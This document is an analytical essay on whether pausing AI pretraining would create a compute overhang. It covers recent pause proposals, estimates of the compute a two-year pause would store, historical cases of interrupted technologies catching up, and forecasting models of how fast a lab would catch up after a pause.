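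*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had put off pretraining (the initial training on text) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay would give the company time to improve security and alignment. At the usual rate, training compute grows by about 18 percent in six weeks. One reader pointed out that Anthropic could also use the chips to finish models it had already pretrained, and its competitors had not stopped. A delay this short, at only one company, cannot test the forecast, and the model it affects will not exist before 2027.

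OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits on pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) explain in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers would commit not to go below a certain perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Altman had already written in 2023 that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute for new models, so the proposal is less of a reversal of OpenAI's earlier position than it looks.

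Pachocki acknowledges that such a limit does not cover progress outside pretraining. Labs could spend their growing compute on reinforcement learning instead. Less unused compute would build up, but capabilities would keep rising during the supposed pause.

Amodei still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) and wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time for an international agreement. According to Gan, Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, also warns of an overhang, in which compute left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends.

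### How much a two-year pause could store

Suppose that each year a dollar spent on chips buys 1.4 times as much compute as the year before, and that training compute normally grows 4.5-fold a year. After a two-year pause, the same budget would buy 1.4² ≈ 2 times as much compute. Without the pause, training compute would have grown 4.5² ≈ 20-fold. Cheaper chips alone would therefore make up for only a small part of the missed growth, because most of that growth comes from higher spending.

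More recent rates give a similar result. Computation per dollar has grown 1.3-fold a year and training compute 4.2-fold, which over two years comes to 1.7-fold and 18-fold. But companies might keep buying chips during a pause to serve customers with their existing models. Total AI computing capacity, including the gains from better chips, has recently grown 3.3-fold a year. Two more years at that rate would multiply it by 11.

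Researchers might also keep finding better methods. The table is based on the older estimate that methods improve threefold a year, and on the assumption that training gets the same share of all chips after the pause as before. If progress ran at half that speed, methods would improve threefold over the two years instead of ninefold.

| What continues during the two years | Effective training compute when the pause ends, relative to the start | Equivalent progress at the normal rate |
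|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips only, on an unchanged budget | 1.7 times | 2.5 months |
| Chip purchases | 11 times | 11 months |
| Chip purchases, and methods at half speed | 33 times | 17 months |
| Chip purchases, and methods at full speed | 98 times | 22 months |
| Everything (no pause) | 160 times | 24 months |

Using the newer sixfold estimate for methods increases the multiples in the last three rows but changes each entry given in months by less than three months.

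The jump after a pause cannot be larger than the progress missed during it, unless something grows faster during the pause than before it. A two-year pause could store up to two years of progress, which would only return AI to its old trend. The objection to a pause therefore has to be that people would pass through the later levels of capability too quickly, not that AI would end up more capable than if nobody had paused.

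How fast the jump arrives depends on whether chip purchases continued during the pause. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a lab needs about half a year to buy up to $1 billion of chips, one to two years to build a $3 billion data centre, and two to three years to build one that costs $10 billion or more. If purchases had stopped, catching up could take as long as the pause. If they had continued, the chips would already be running in data centres, and a lab could move many of them from serving customers to training within weeks, though the training run would still take months.

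A lab would have to use compute for new training before it gained anything from two years of research, because better methods do not improve a finished model. If that research had used only small experiments, engineers would also have to find out which methods work at full size.

The argument is stronger for the number of copies. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a recent year. If it kept growing at that rate through a two-year pause, the first model trained afterwards could run in about 21 times as many copies as the same model could have at the start, even if it were only slightly more capable than existing models.

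### A search through other technologies

In December 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for the same pattern in other technologies. He wanted a case where an external event, such as a war or a ban, had interrupted a clear trend while an important input kept improving, and where rapid growth back to the old trend had followed. He went through the 135 entries of the Performance Curve Database, most of which track cost and production, and 21 case studies from AI Impacts' work on discontinuities. Together these contained several hundred graphs.

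He found one near match, the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War moved industry to other work. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and substantial progress resumed only in 1963. Engineers had by then developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and the record rose extremely fast for two years. It did not quite reach the pre-war trend, and then progress stopped again.

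Even this example is a poor guide to AI. Record-breaking cars have little economic or military value, and the most expensive ones cost only tens of millions of dollars. Heninger thought that if the technology had mattered more, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner, which would have made progress smoother.

The curve for optical cables looks even more like a pause followed by a jump, but the cause was technical. Moving from the third generation of cables to the fourth took three simultaneous design changes, whereas most other transitions took one. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast periods as physicists exhausted one design and invented another. Because these slowdowns had technical causes, neither case is evidence about the effects of a ban.

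Heninger also considered technologies that governments had banned and later permitted. He could not find comparable prices for alcohol from before and after US Prohibition (1920–1933). Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

### Why interrupted technologies rarely catch up

Heninger offered three explanations. One is that temporary bans rarely end completely, because the coalition that passed a ban still exists when it is due to expire, while the industry that opposes it has become poorer. For example, in 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA. A conference at Asilomar replaced the ban with strict guidelines a year later, and the rules are still tighter than before 1974.

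A ban also drives away investors and staff. Venture capital may return quickly afterwards, but students will have chosen other careers and experienced people will have left. The input may also stop improving if the banned technology was one of its main uses. Racing cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines, whereas AI now dominates the market for advanced processors. In the quarter that ended in January 2024, data centres already accounted for 83 percent of NVIDIA's revenue.

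He concluded that an overhang after a pause is plausible and worth considering, but that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. He also compared AI to nuclear power, whose construction costs fell in the 1960s and then rose as safety rules tightened. Supporters of looser rules hope for a tenfold fall, back to 1960s levels. If they extended the 1960s decline to the present, as the overhang argument does with the trend in AI, they would expect a millionfold fall.

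A commenter replied that nuclear power does have an overhang, because engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. The commenter predicted that if governments relaxed the rules, growth would be slow while the industry rebuilt its workforce and suppliers, and then faster than before. The industry would still not fully catch up, and the cost of materials would rule out a millionfold saving. The forecast is reasonable, but nobody has relaxed the rules enough to test it.

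Another commenter proposed the navies of the 1920s and 1930s as an example. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 nearly ended battleship construction, and it lapsed in 1936. By the commenter's figures, the US fleet grew from about 2 million tons in 1940 to 11 million in 1945. Aircraft had improved throughout the treaty years, so the new carriers were far more useful than earlier ones.

Heninger found a similar pattern for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. He then learned that the tonnage data mixed warships with supply ships and were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. A naval historian in the discussion said the United States built so many carriers because it was at war. The war explains the timing better than the treaty does, since the largest growth came years after the treaty ended.

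The naval case still shows a weakness in Heninger's reassurance about how bans end. Governments might abandon an AI treaty because one of them broke it or a war started, and they would then have strong reasons to build as fast as they could. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* also raises the possibility that many developers would crowd just below a forbidden level of capability, ready to race when the moratorium ends.

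Heninger's search is weaker evidence than its several hundred graphs suggest, because a graph is relevant only if it includes a pause that had an external cause, ended completely, and left the input free to improve. Many of the graphs show pauses followed by similar or slower growth, but he did not count how many of those pauses met these conditions. The land speed record is the only case he identified that clearly meets them, and growth did accelerate there. Hard-drive prices after the Thai floods of 2011 are evidence against catch-up. Catch-up looks rare in the study largely because the conditions for it are rare.

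AI might also meet those conditions more easily than most technologies. Existing models already earn money, so a pause in training would not necessarily drive away investors, and customers would still need chips. Developers could use the same chips for training once it became legal again. But much of today's chip spending is a bet on future models. If people expected a ban to last, purchases would probably fall well below the rate assumed in the table.

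### What models of a slowdown predict

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled what happens if compute keeps growing but more slowly. Their measure of capability is METR's time horizon, which they treat as a function of effective compute. They assume that researchers find better methods mainly by running experiments, which also take compute. In the long run this gives:

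growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute for research and training

In the model, if compute grows half as fast, time horizons do too. Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which includes several sizes trained with the same methods. On a logarithmic scale, time horizons rose almost in a straight line with training compute over about four orders of magnitude. But the check covers only two families, and the line flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute.

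They then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at roughly its old pace until about 2028 and then more slowly. An AI that can do a month-long task with 50 percent reliability would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years.

The faster of these forecasts is already too slow. It assumes that time horizons double every seven months, but the latest estimate of the doubling time is about 110 days. If the best models can now handle tasks that take a working week, two more doublings would bring them to month-long tasks by the summer of 2027. The link between compute and time horizons remains untested, because OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled in 2026. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI researchers could replace scarce experiments.

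The model implies that if a pause held experimental compute fixed, methods would keep improving, but more and more slowly. The last pause row of the table is therefore too generous. Once compute returned to its old path, methods would also move back towards their old path. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of such an adjustment takes months, provided compute is growing fast.

Gan models how quickly a lab catches up after a pause. In his scenario, a lab working at full speed takes 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at nearly everything. If the lab pauses for a year at the start, it resumes research at twice its old speed. By Gan's formula, the work then takes about 11 months, so the lab finishes about 5 months later than it would have without the pause.

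This year-long pause adds 12 months with the first system but removes 7 months with the more capable ones. It is a net loss if a later month is worth more than about 1.8 earlier months, but nobody has measured their relative value. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is more valuable, so people should be willing to give up time now to have more of it later. This is presumably because researchers can learn more about safety from systems close to the dangerous ones.

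Gan also finds a case in which catching up quickly is an advantage. In his scenario, danger comes both from each month a powerful model is in use and from each advance to a stronger one. If safety research achieves nothing, the year-long pause still lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 70, because the lab spends less time with its later, more dangerous models. A pause that begins after month 13 raises the risk, because a dangerous model is then in use throughout the pause.

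The benefit depends on Gan's assumption that the danger of an advance is determined only by its size, but speed is what worries people about an overhang. He acknowledges that if the danger rises more steeply with speed, faster catch-up could make the pause harmful. The 75 percent figure is also a judgment by the AI Futures Project and isn't based on measurement.

Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds that under many assumptions, the best course for people alive today is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Bostrom adds that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, and according to Gan, he lists a compute overhang among the ways it could backfire. A late pause is justified only if it allows productive safety work, because in Gan's scenario, waiting while a dangerous model exists has its own downside.

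### Early scaling also produces chips

Since 2020, capabilities have risen without a sudden jump equal to several years of progress, as the case for early scaling predicts. But extrapolating the trend gives the same prediction, and there is no comparison case in which developers held back.

The case for early scaling also assumes that the supply of chips does not depend on AI. That was nearly true when researchers trained networks on cards made for video games. Since 2022, however, better chips have accounted for only a small part of the growth in AI computing capacity. The rest, a factor of about 2.5 a year, has come from buying more chips, mostly because AI companies and their suppliers expect larger and more useful models. Without that demand, the stock of chips suitable for AI would have grown much more slowly.

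Early scaling has created much of the hardware that a future pause could leave available for a jump. The share of all AI chips used by the largest training runs has grown by roughly a quarter each year, but the computing capacity outside those runs has still about tripled annually. Most of that capacity now serves customers and runs experiments, but its owners could use it for training after a pause.
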